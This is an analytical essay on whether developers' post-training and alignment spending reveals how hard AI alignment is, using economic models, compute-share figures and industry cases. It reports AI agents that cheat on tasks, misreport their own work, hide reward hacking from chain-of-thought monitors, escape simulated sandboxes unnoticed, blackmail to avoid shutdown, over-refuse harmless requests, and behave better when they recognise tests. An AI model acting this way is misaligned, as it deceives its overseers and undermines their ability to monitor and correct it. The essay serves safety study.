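A figure for all safety work avoids some of these gaps. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of AI R&D computing during one week in July. It published the estimate with measures of how much AI research its AI systems do themselves and how well people can oversee its agents. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of the same computing. The two shares may overlap, because AI agents can do safety research.

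The 6% is safety's share of all R&D computing, including pretraining and experiments, so it doesn't give alignment's share of post-training. If post-training took 30% of R&D computing and all the safety work happened there, safety work made up 20% of post-training. If only a third of the safety work happened there, and the rest went to things such as studying how models work internally, the share was about 7%. If post-training took 60% of R&D computing, the same two assumptions give 10% and about 3%. The published figure is therefore compatible with alignment shares from about 3% to 20%, and this range doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as safety work.

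EconoTimes does not report which activities Anthropic counted as safety, and the 6% figure could depend heavily on that choice. If Anthropic left out the mixed reinforcement learning stage that Kaplan described, the 6% excludes some of the company's most direct alignment training. If it counted the whole stage, the 6% includes a lot of science and coding. Anthropic might also have divided the stage by type of task, which would have the same problem as dividing DeepSeek's.

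The measurements also cover a short period, so the safety share they show may not be typical. A company that used 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for other research would have a safety share of 6%. If a training run using 40 of those 94 units finished and the company gave the chips to customers, the share would rise to 10% with no additional safety work. Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to change if AI companies coordinated to slow down. Finding out whether the share is stable would require repeating the measurement over many weeks, covering different phases of a model's development.

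### Rules for sorting the work

In November 2026 several writers proposed ways to sort AI companies' computing by purpose. They wanted to slow the development of the most capable models by limiting the computing used for capability research, which requires deciding what counts as capability research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggested regular reports, checked by outside auditors, that could separate AI R&D from safety R&D and from running models for customers.

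*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report the share of their computing that goes to capability work. A company would log the computing used by each job and, for research jobs, the person responsible, the code and the data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs, counting a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, and most of the rest to serve customers. The company would also publish descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, which would make it harder to hide capability work in that category.

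Westover and Sheffield argue that a limit on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or rename their projects to get around it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They propose a narrower one, partly so that a company under a limit could still use its remaining computing power to improve safety. They are also willing to ignore activities that use little computing power.

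Both proposals are stricter about what counts as safety than about what counts as capability. That makes sense for their purpose, because the dangerous mistake would be to let capability research continue under another name. But using these rules to measure alignment effort would underestimate it. Dean and Larsen's rule would count securing graders against reward hacking as capability work, since it makes reinforcement learning more productive. Ignoring activities that need little computing would leave out a team that spent a year reading transcripts of agents' behaviour, even though that team might do more for alignment than a large training run.

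The size of the effect is easy to see with an invented company that divides 100 units of post-training effort among five kinds of work:

| Work | Units | Alignment effort if joint work counts as capability | Alignment effort if joint work counts as alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and mathematics | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Following general instructions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Securing graders against reward hacking | 10 | 0 | 10 |
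| Training in honesty and refusals | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Audits for misbehaviour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 45 |

The alignment share is 15% under one rule and 45% under the other. If the other numbers stay the same, switching from the first rule to the second triples any estimate of required effort based on that share.

Using the same rule every year would help with comparisons over time, but the trend would still depend on which rule was chosen. Suppose that next year the company moves 10 units from coding to securing its graders. The share counted as alignment would stay at 15% under the strict rule but rise by more than a fifth, to 55%, under the generous one. A developer could publish both totals, which would at least show how much of the budget is in dispute.

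The overlap also matters in economic theory. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In one set of comparisons, the lab had to commit to fixed shares before it knew how safety technology would turn out. Committing early had little downside unless safety work also advanced capability.

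### Whether capability training counts as alignment

Someone could object to this sorting because, if an aligned model is one that does what its users want, training it to fix bugs or fill in spreadsheets correctly is alignment work. The InstructGPT team used "alignment" in much this way when it aligned a model by teaching it to follow instructions. On this view, the capability share of the budget is close to zero, and the first premise holds after all.

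The objection is partly right. The standard limits the rate of serious misbehaviour, whatever causes it. A coding agent that deletes a user's files because it misreads a command fails the user as badly as one that deletes them on purpose, and better coding training would prevent some of these mistakes. If such training is part of the cheapest way to reach the standard, it counts as part of the required effort.

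A model can get better at finishing tasks without getting better behaved. An agent asked to speed up a slow website might succeed by switching off the backups. Anthropic's phrase about harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task describes a model trying very hard to complete its assigned task. More training on finishing tasks could make this problem worse.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files 10 times in a million sessions, 9 times by mistake and once knowingly, because that was the quickest way to finish. After further training in coding, it deletes files 3 times by mistake and 5 times knowingly. The total has fallen to 8, so the training helped overall. After still more training, it might do so 2 times by mistake and 12 times knowingly, for a total of 14, which is worse than at the start. All of this training made the agent better at its job. No one could tell from the budget when it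 stopped helping with alignment, because that depends on how often the agent misbehaves.

The growing-budget argument would still fail if we accepted the objection in full. If the whole budget counts as alignment effort, the alignment share is a known and stable 100%. But "alignment" then includes skill at every task people want done, and those tasks change. Developers retire tasks that their models have mastered and buy harder ones. An agent that could fix one bug last year may have to maintain a whole program this year. Spending that rises for this reason shows that more capable models cost more to train. People who say that alignment is getting harder usually mean that it takes more effort to stop a model from doing serious harm. That is a more worrying claim, and they would need other evidence for it.

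## Why spending follows competition as well as need

Even if every dollar of a post-training budget went to alignment, the total would measure difficulty only if developers spent about as much as the job required. They often have reasons to spend more or less. A company buys as much alignment work as it thinks is worth the money, which depends on what misbehaviour would cost it and what else it could do with the same chips and staff.

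### OpenAI's choice for GPT-5

Epoch AI gives commercial reasons for a large increase in post-training for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer cuts pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and keeps post-training spending at $2 million, so post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9%.

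OpenAI also scaled up post-training itself, partly because it gave better returns and partly because of competition. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or more experiments than OpenAI could manage. Epoch AI thinks the company therefore chose a smaller model and scaled up its post-training until it ran short of time, data and computing for experiments. With another six months, OpenAI would probably have spent more on post-training, even though the model would have been no harder to align.

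Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, partly from press reports. OpenAI may also have had alignment reasons for the increase, but Epoch AI's account explains it without them. Someone who used post-training spending on GPT-5 to judge how hard the model was to align would mostly be measuring how badly OpenAI wanted to catch up in coding.

### The superalignment pledge

Commercial pressure can also draw resources away from alignment. In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this problem over four years.

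Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. One of Kahn's sources said the company never made clear whether it had promised 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The first would be four times as much as the second, but the team seems to have received less than either. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, put its share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

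OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. In a resignation statement that Fortune (2024) quotes, Leike said safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Much of this comes from anonymous sources and from people who had fallen out with the company. The team's share also covered only part of OpenAI's alignment effort, since the superalignment team worked mainly on future systems while other staff trained ChatGPT to behave well. Still, the promised share was 10 to 20 times the reported one, and the problem had not become easier in the meantime. Judging its difficulty by the pledge would therefore have given a very different answer from judging it by what the team received.

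### A model of how much a developer will spend

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far a developer's chosen effort can differ from the required effort.

Suppose that a coding agent would wreck *f*₀ = 1,000 customers' projects a year if its developer did no alignment work, and that *x* units of effort cut this number to

*f*₀ · e^(−*kx*).

Here *k* measures how well the effort works. With *k* = 1, one unit prevents 63% of the failures that remain. With *k* = 0.1, it prevents about 10% of them, so a smaller *k* means a harder problem. Each failure costs the developer *D* = $10,000 in refunds and lost customers, and each unit of effort costs *c* = $1 million. The developer chooses *x* to minimise its own losses plus the cost of the effort:

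*D* · *f*₀ · e^(−*kx*) + *c* · *x*.

More effort lowers the first term and raises the second. The developer should keep buying effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when *k* · *D* · *f*₀ · e^(−*kx*) = *c*. Solving for *x* gives

chosen effort = ln(*D* · *f*₀ · *k* / *c*) / *k*,

or nothing if that number is negative. Let the standard be ten failures a year. Meeting it takes a hundredfold cut, so the required effort is ln(100) / *k*.

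| | Easy problem (*k* = 1) | Medium problem (*k* = 0.3) | Hard problem (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen effort | $2.3 million | $3.7 million | $0 |
| Failures left per year | 100 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Required effort | $4.6 million | $15.4 million | $46 million |

The developer spends more on the medium problem than on the easy one, as assumed in the growing-budget argument. But it spends nothing on the hard problem, because the first $1 million would prevent about 95 failures and save only $950,000 in refunds.

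Spending peaks at about $3.7 million, when *k* is near 0.27. Any smaller amount above zero could result from either of two problems. A developer that spends $2.3 million may face the easy problem, which requires $4.6 million, or one with a *k* of about 0.14, which requires about $34 million.

Spending also depends on how much the developer stands to lose. Suppose banks start to use the agent and each failure costs the developer $100,000. The developer then spends $4.6 million, $11.3 million and $23 million on the three problems. Spending now rises with difficulty, so it is a better guide to difficulty than before, though it still falls short of the required effort on the medium and hard problems. But spending on the medium problem has tripled, from $3.7 million to $11.3 million, although the problem has not changed.

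Using the same figures, suppose most of the harm falls on other people, so that each failure costs the developer $10,000 and outsiders $90,000. Someone who counted all the losses would spend $23 million on the hard problem, but a developer that counted only its own would spend nothing.

Competition can raise or lower the developer's spending. If a rival is about to launch, delay becomes expensive. Suppose each unit of effort also costs the developer $1 million in lost sales. Its alignment spending on the medium problem then falls from $3.7 million to $1.4 million. But if the rival's agent is better behaved, unhappy customers can switch to it, so each failure costs more and the developer has a reason to spend more.

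Real developers don't know *k* in advance, and *D* covers only the failures that somebody notices. The model also assumes that alignment work only prevents failures. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that training from human feedback also makes the product more useful. When alignment work does that, a developer will pay for some of it even if failures cost the company nothing.

### Safety computing as a choice

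Gan studies a related decision in more detail, that of a regulator who controls how one lab divides its computing. Gan assumes that 50% initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate of 6% for its R&D computing. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger of losing control of AI. Returns diminish, and doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing.

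The regulator can make room for more safety research by accepting a loss of services to customers. If it keeps capability research at 50% and accepts an 11.5% loss while the lab develops its most capable systems, it can triple the safety share to 14.8%. By Gan's formula, a 23% loss would allow a safety share of about 23%. The danger is the same in each case, and so is the productivity of safety research. The safety share rises only because the regulator is willing to give up more services.

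In Gan's main scenario, an 11.5% sacrifice lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the lab does proportionally more of the safety work early. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an assumption, not an estimate.

The regulator could also take the computing from capability research, but halving the research share would delay the finished system by 4.1 months in a scenario that otherwise lasts 18. In Gan's baseline, the regulator should take computing only from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of the lab's computing once capability research ends. Otherwise it should take some from capability research too. The best source of computing for safety work therefore depends partly on future demand for chatbots and coding agents.

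The lab in Gan's model has no aims of its own, and a deadline represents its rivals. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), studies labs that race each other and treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. It cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed. These results are theoretical, so they don't show how much less real labs spend because of competition. But neither the prize for arriving first nor the number of rivals changes how much effort a given model requires.

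### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe what could hurt its business, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives some idea of the pressures on a leading developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the terms of the model, it can count other people's losses in *D*, but the duty to balance these interests does not determine how much weight each one gets.

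The filing also helps explain why alignment effort is expensive. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. A month of alignment training on a set of chips can therefore cost the company a month of sales from those chips, which no post-training budget would list.

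In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. Some imbalance is normal in a document written for investors, and a company can stress profit to its shareholders while spending heavily on safety, so the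 filing is better evidence of the pressures on Anthropic's budget than of how the company divides it.

### Whether markets punish bad behaviour

A defender of the second premise could reply that failures harm developers more than a simple model predicts. Customers drop an agent that deletes their files, and a public scandal can drive away staff and investors. If these losses are large enough, developers will spend about what is required.

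Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes such forces are strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

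Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. But even if it is right, spending can be a poor guide to difficulty. A company that copies a safety practice to win recruits will spend more on alignment, even though its models may be no harder to align than before.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is better evidence that bad test results can hold back a product. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and it was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be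 unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

The model's results change if the developer has a firm standard for release. Suppose it refuses to sell an agent that causes more than ten failures a year and expects to earn $20 million from one that meets the standard. It spends $4.6 million to solve the easy problem and $15.4 million to solve the medium one, but cancels the agent with the hard problem because solving it would cost $46 million. Spending equals the required effort for every agent it releases, so the second premise holds.

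It is less clear that OpenAI has such a bar. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, and a company that judges each model by the last one has no standard fixed in advance. Cancelling the release may also have cost OpenAI less than most such decisions would. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers would also have noticed an agent that misreported its own work or used tools without asking, and market pressure should be strongest against failures like these. Even so, Zeff says major developers rarely drop a release over safety.

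The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggests that released models misbehave at different rates. One would not expect this if every developer held its models to a similar standard. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

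| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The smaller gaps in cheating rates may be due to chance. For example, Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to dismiss as chance. Their rates differ almost eightfold, even though Google had the same reputation to protect when it released each model. Buyers didn't have these scores when the models came out, so publishing them may make cheating more damaging to developers in future.

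A developer can also do well on one kind of failure and badly on another. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of successful attack in Gray Swan's test, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Google may have worked harder on prompt injection because business customers worry about it, or its methods may work better on that problem.

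The scores don't separate effort from difficulty, because the companies have not disclosed what they spent on alignment for each model. How far failures fall depends on the amount of effort (*x*) multiplied by how well each unit of it works (*k*). If both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have cheated in 80% of runs without any alignment work, Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% takes a *kx* of 2.3, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% takes only 0.24. Google might have put nine or ten times as much effort into Gemini 4 Neon, on an equally hard problem. Or it might have put the same effort into both models, and each unit worked nine or ten times as well on Gemini 4 Neon. The two models may also have started from different rates, if the capability training for one of them rewarded more cheating. Published budgets would supply *x*, but nobody could work out *k* without also knowing each model's starting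 rate.

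## Failures that go unmeasured and effort that falls short

A developer that trains its model until the test results look good enough spends money only on fixing the failures its tests reveal. Failures the tests miss still count towards the true rate of serious misbehaviour, so the third premise, that the finished model met the standard, can be false without anyone at the company knowing.

### A model that passes its tests

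Suppose people use an agent in 1,000 equally common situations, and the developer has tests for 600 of them. Before alignment training, the agent misbehaves 10% of the time in every situation. The developer then trains it on examples that resemble the tests. The rate falls to 0.5% in the tested situations but only to 8% in the others.

| Situations | Rate before training | Rate after training | Failures after training, if each situation comes up once |
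|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tested | 10% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 400 untested | 10% | 8% | 32 |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 3.5% | 35 |

The standard is a failure rate of at most 1%. The tests show 0.5%, so the developer releases the agent and stops paying for alignment work. The true rate is 3.5%, so the agent misses the standard without anyone noticing.

More training of the same kind would not be enough. Even if the agent never failed in a tested situation again, the 400 untested situations would still produce 32 failures in 1,000, or 3.2%. To meet the standard, the developer would have to cut the failure rate in untested situations from 8% to 1.75%, and it could not tell from its tests whether it had succeeded. If it wrote more tests instead, and the failure rates in tested and untested situations stayed the same, it would need tests for just over 93% of all situations.

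In symbols, let *p* be the share of situations that have tests, *t* the failure rate in those situations and *u* the rate in the rest. Then

true rate = *p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *u*.

The developer measures *t* with its tests and spends its budget on lowering it. Nobody measures *u*, and the developer can know *p* only if it knows everything people do with the agent.

Even *t* may be wrong. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that the prompts in traditional tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Narrow prompts leave some situations untested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a customer in the same situation.

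Unseen failures also give a developer less reason to spend. In the earlier model of chosen effort, halving the losses the developer sees on the easy problem cuts its spending from $2.3 million to $1.6 million, while the required effort stays at $4.6 million.

### What spending implies about required effort

If a model met the standard, aligning it required no more effort than the developer put in. If the model missed the standard, aligning it required more effort, provided that the developer spent its money well. If nobody knows whether the model met the standard, the developer's effort sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effort required.

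The total post-training budget is less informative than the part spent on alignment. It is still an upper limit on the required effort when a model meets the standard. But when a model misses the standard, we learn only that alignment required more than the part spent on it. That part may be small, so the required effort could be less than the total budget.

| What people know about the model | What its alignment effort implies | What its total post-training budget implies |
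|---|---|---|
| It met the standard | Required effort is the same or lower | Required effort is the same or lower, if little alignment work happened elsewhere |
| It missed the standard | Required effort is higher, if the developer spent the money well | Nothing |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the training in the 1,000-situation example took 5 units of effort, all well spent. The developer believes the agent met the standard and concludes that the required effort was at most 5 units. The required effort was actually more than 5 units and could be infinite.

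The small-budget argument depends on proof that a model met a standard, which is harder to get than proof that it missed one. If the agent failed in 2% of the 600 tested situations, those 12 failures would make its true failure rate at least 1.2% across all 1,000 situations, whatever it did in the other 400. But no result in the 600 could show that it met the standard, because the other 400 might still produce too many failures.

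Some developers and testers already say that present methods fall short. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, and *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company does not think the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved. If they are right, a small alignment budget more likely reflects a shortfall than an easy problem. But neither organisation gave a numerical standard, so we cannot work out the size of the shortfall from their statements.

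A developer can also spend more than it needs to. Llama 2's chat models, which Meta released in July 2023, may be an example. Users found that the models refused innocent requests, such as how to make spicy mayo or how to "kill" a process (stop a running program). Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* describes these complaints and notes that, in Meta's own evaluation, the models had refused up to 27% of borderline requests.

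Most explanations at the time blamed too much reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Interconnects, reward models agreed with human raters only 65–75% of the time on comparisons outside their training data. If a developer trains a language model against a reward model for too long, it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even while its results on broader tests get worse. If those explanations are right, Meta could have stopped sooner, spent less and released a better model.

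Other explanations for the refusals don't involve the amount of training. Some people wondered whether the instructions placed before each conversation caused them. Interconnects also cites Anthropic's suggestion that developers should make a model helpful first and harmless afterwards, because doing both at once makes it evasive. Even if Meta did overspend on teaching refusals, it may have underspent on something else, since a model that won't explain how to make mayonnaise can still give dangerous advice in a situation that no rater tried.

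### Training on the test

Anthropic has run an experiment close to the 1,000-situation example with real models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied agentic misalignment, the failure that Leike had reported as falling to about zero. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model has a goal and could reach it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

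When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for teaching good conduct came from ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. That had been enough while people mostly used the models as chatbots. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent largely because its safety training had not covered that role, so it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction. Small details of a test could therefore change the result. In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

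The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. They then tried answers that also explained the ethical reasoning. For a different dataset, they wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

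| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same test score, but the models did not behave equally well. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, which check situations the developer did not use to train the model or choose the training method. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. In the example's terms, the test-like data lowered *t* but left *u* about the same.

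Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The near-zero rate of misbehavior that Leike reported for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence that alignment is easy than it first appears. Later models are better evidence for the optimists' view because they improved in situations unlike their training.

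The quantity of training data would also have been a misleading measure of difficulty. One route needed 28 times as much data as the other to get the test score down to about 1%, yet it left more misbehaviour behind. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test distribution risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Most of these experiments used older models and relied on Anthropic's own audits to evaluate them. Those audits detected the difference here, but an audit also leaves untested any behavior the auditor did not think to provoke.

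### Better behaved or better hidden

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about this difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Karnofsky compares AI with cars. A carmaker crashes test cars, and the results give a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Karnofsky gives four reasons why testing an AI system may not work as well:

- In the "Lance Armstrong problem", a system that seems well behaved may only be good at hiding what it does, as the cyclist hid his drug use through seven Tour de France wins.
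- In the "King Lear problem", a system that behaves well while people control it may stop once it has power over them, as Lear's two older daughters did.
- In the "lab mice problem", researchers can test only the systems that exist, which may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous.
- In the "first contact problem", systems far more capable than people may behave in ways that nobody can anticipate.

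Karnofsky imagines researchers who change how they train a model and then find fewer cases of deception. The model may have become less deceptive. It may also have become better at deceiving, or better at judging when people would catch it. The developer gets the same test result and spends the same amount in all three cases.

When Karnofsky wrote, researchers had few clear examples of models deceiving the people in charge of them. By late 2026 they had real cases to study, including one from Google in which training made misbehaviour harder to see.

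Google's model, like most current ones, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers can check this text, often called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Researchers from several AI companies and institutes recommended the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.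 The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. It would have mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. A developer that relied on reading the reasoning would have recorded a 10% drop in shortcuts while the actual number rose. One that counted only the hacking-related terms would have seen a much larger improvement. Either way, the developer would have had less reason to spend money on the problem while it was getting worse.

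Google noticed because it also examined the solutions. It has since cited this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Monitors that catch less

Even without such accidents, models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that people can catch it when it does something undesirable. AISI found, when testing new models before release, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

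Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved ones that would take at most about 6. A model that can do this much without writing can also plan more without leaving a written record.

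AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they leave things out without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed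 the most complicated steps.

These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Ifeng adds that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own activity logs, but had said so openly in their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. The results therefore show only that developers would find hidden misbehaviour harder to notice, not that it is already common.

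Weaker monitoring can lower spending even if the model has not changed. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions and the standard is 1%. If monitors catch 80% of the cases, the developer sees a rate of 1.6% and keeps paying for alignment work. If they catch only 40%, the developer sees 0.8% and stops, even though meeting the standard would take the same effort.

Some of the spending may weaken monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing their steps down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining improves the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, two of the main post-training expenses, can improve the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models' written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring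 as developers scale the models up. A company that doubled its reinforcement learning could therefore find fewer failures partly because its monitors had become worse at catching them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests. Models now often suspect they are being tested. In one of the pre-release tests that Ifeng describes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already affected alignment test results.

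*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. If a developer's tests resembled the version with the extra line and real work resembled the version without it, the tests would miss about four-fifths of the cheating.

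The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison used a single task, and the line came from earlier experiments in which it had seemed the most telling change. But peralice also describes a mistake that would be easy to repeat. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments. When the grader marked runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected false alarms, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. Looking closer, peralice found that the model had reported numbers different from those in its code.

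Changing a model's internals has given a similar but weaker result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested. The model then misbehaved moderately more in automated audits, at a rate above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other representations, or random ones, had much smaller effects. Awareness of the test seems to have made this model look better than it was, though not by an enormous amount.

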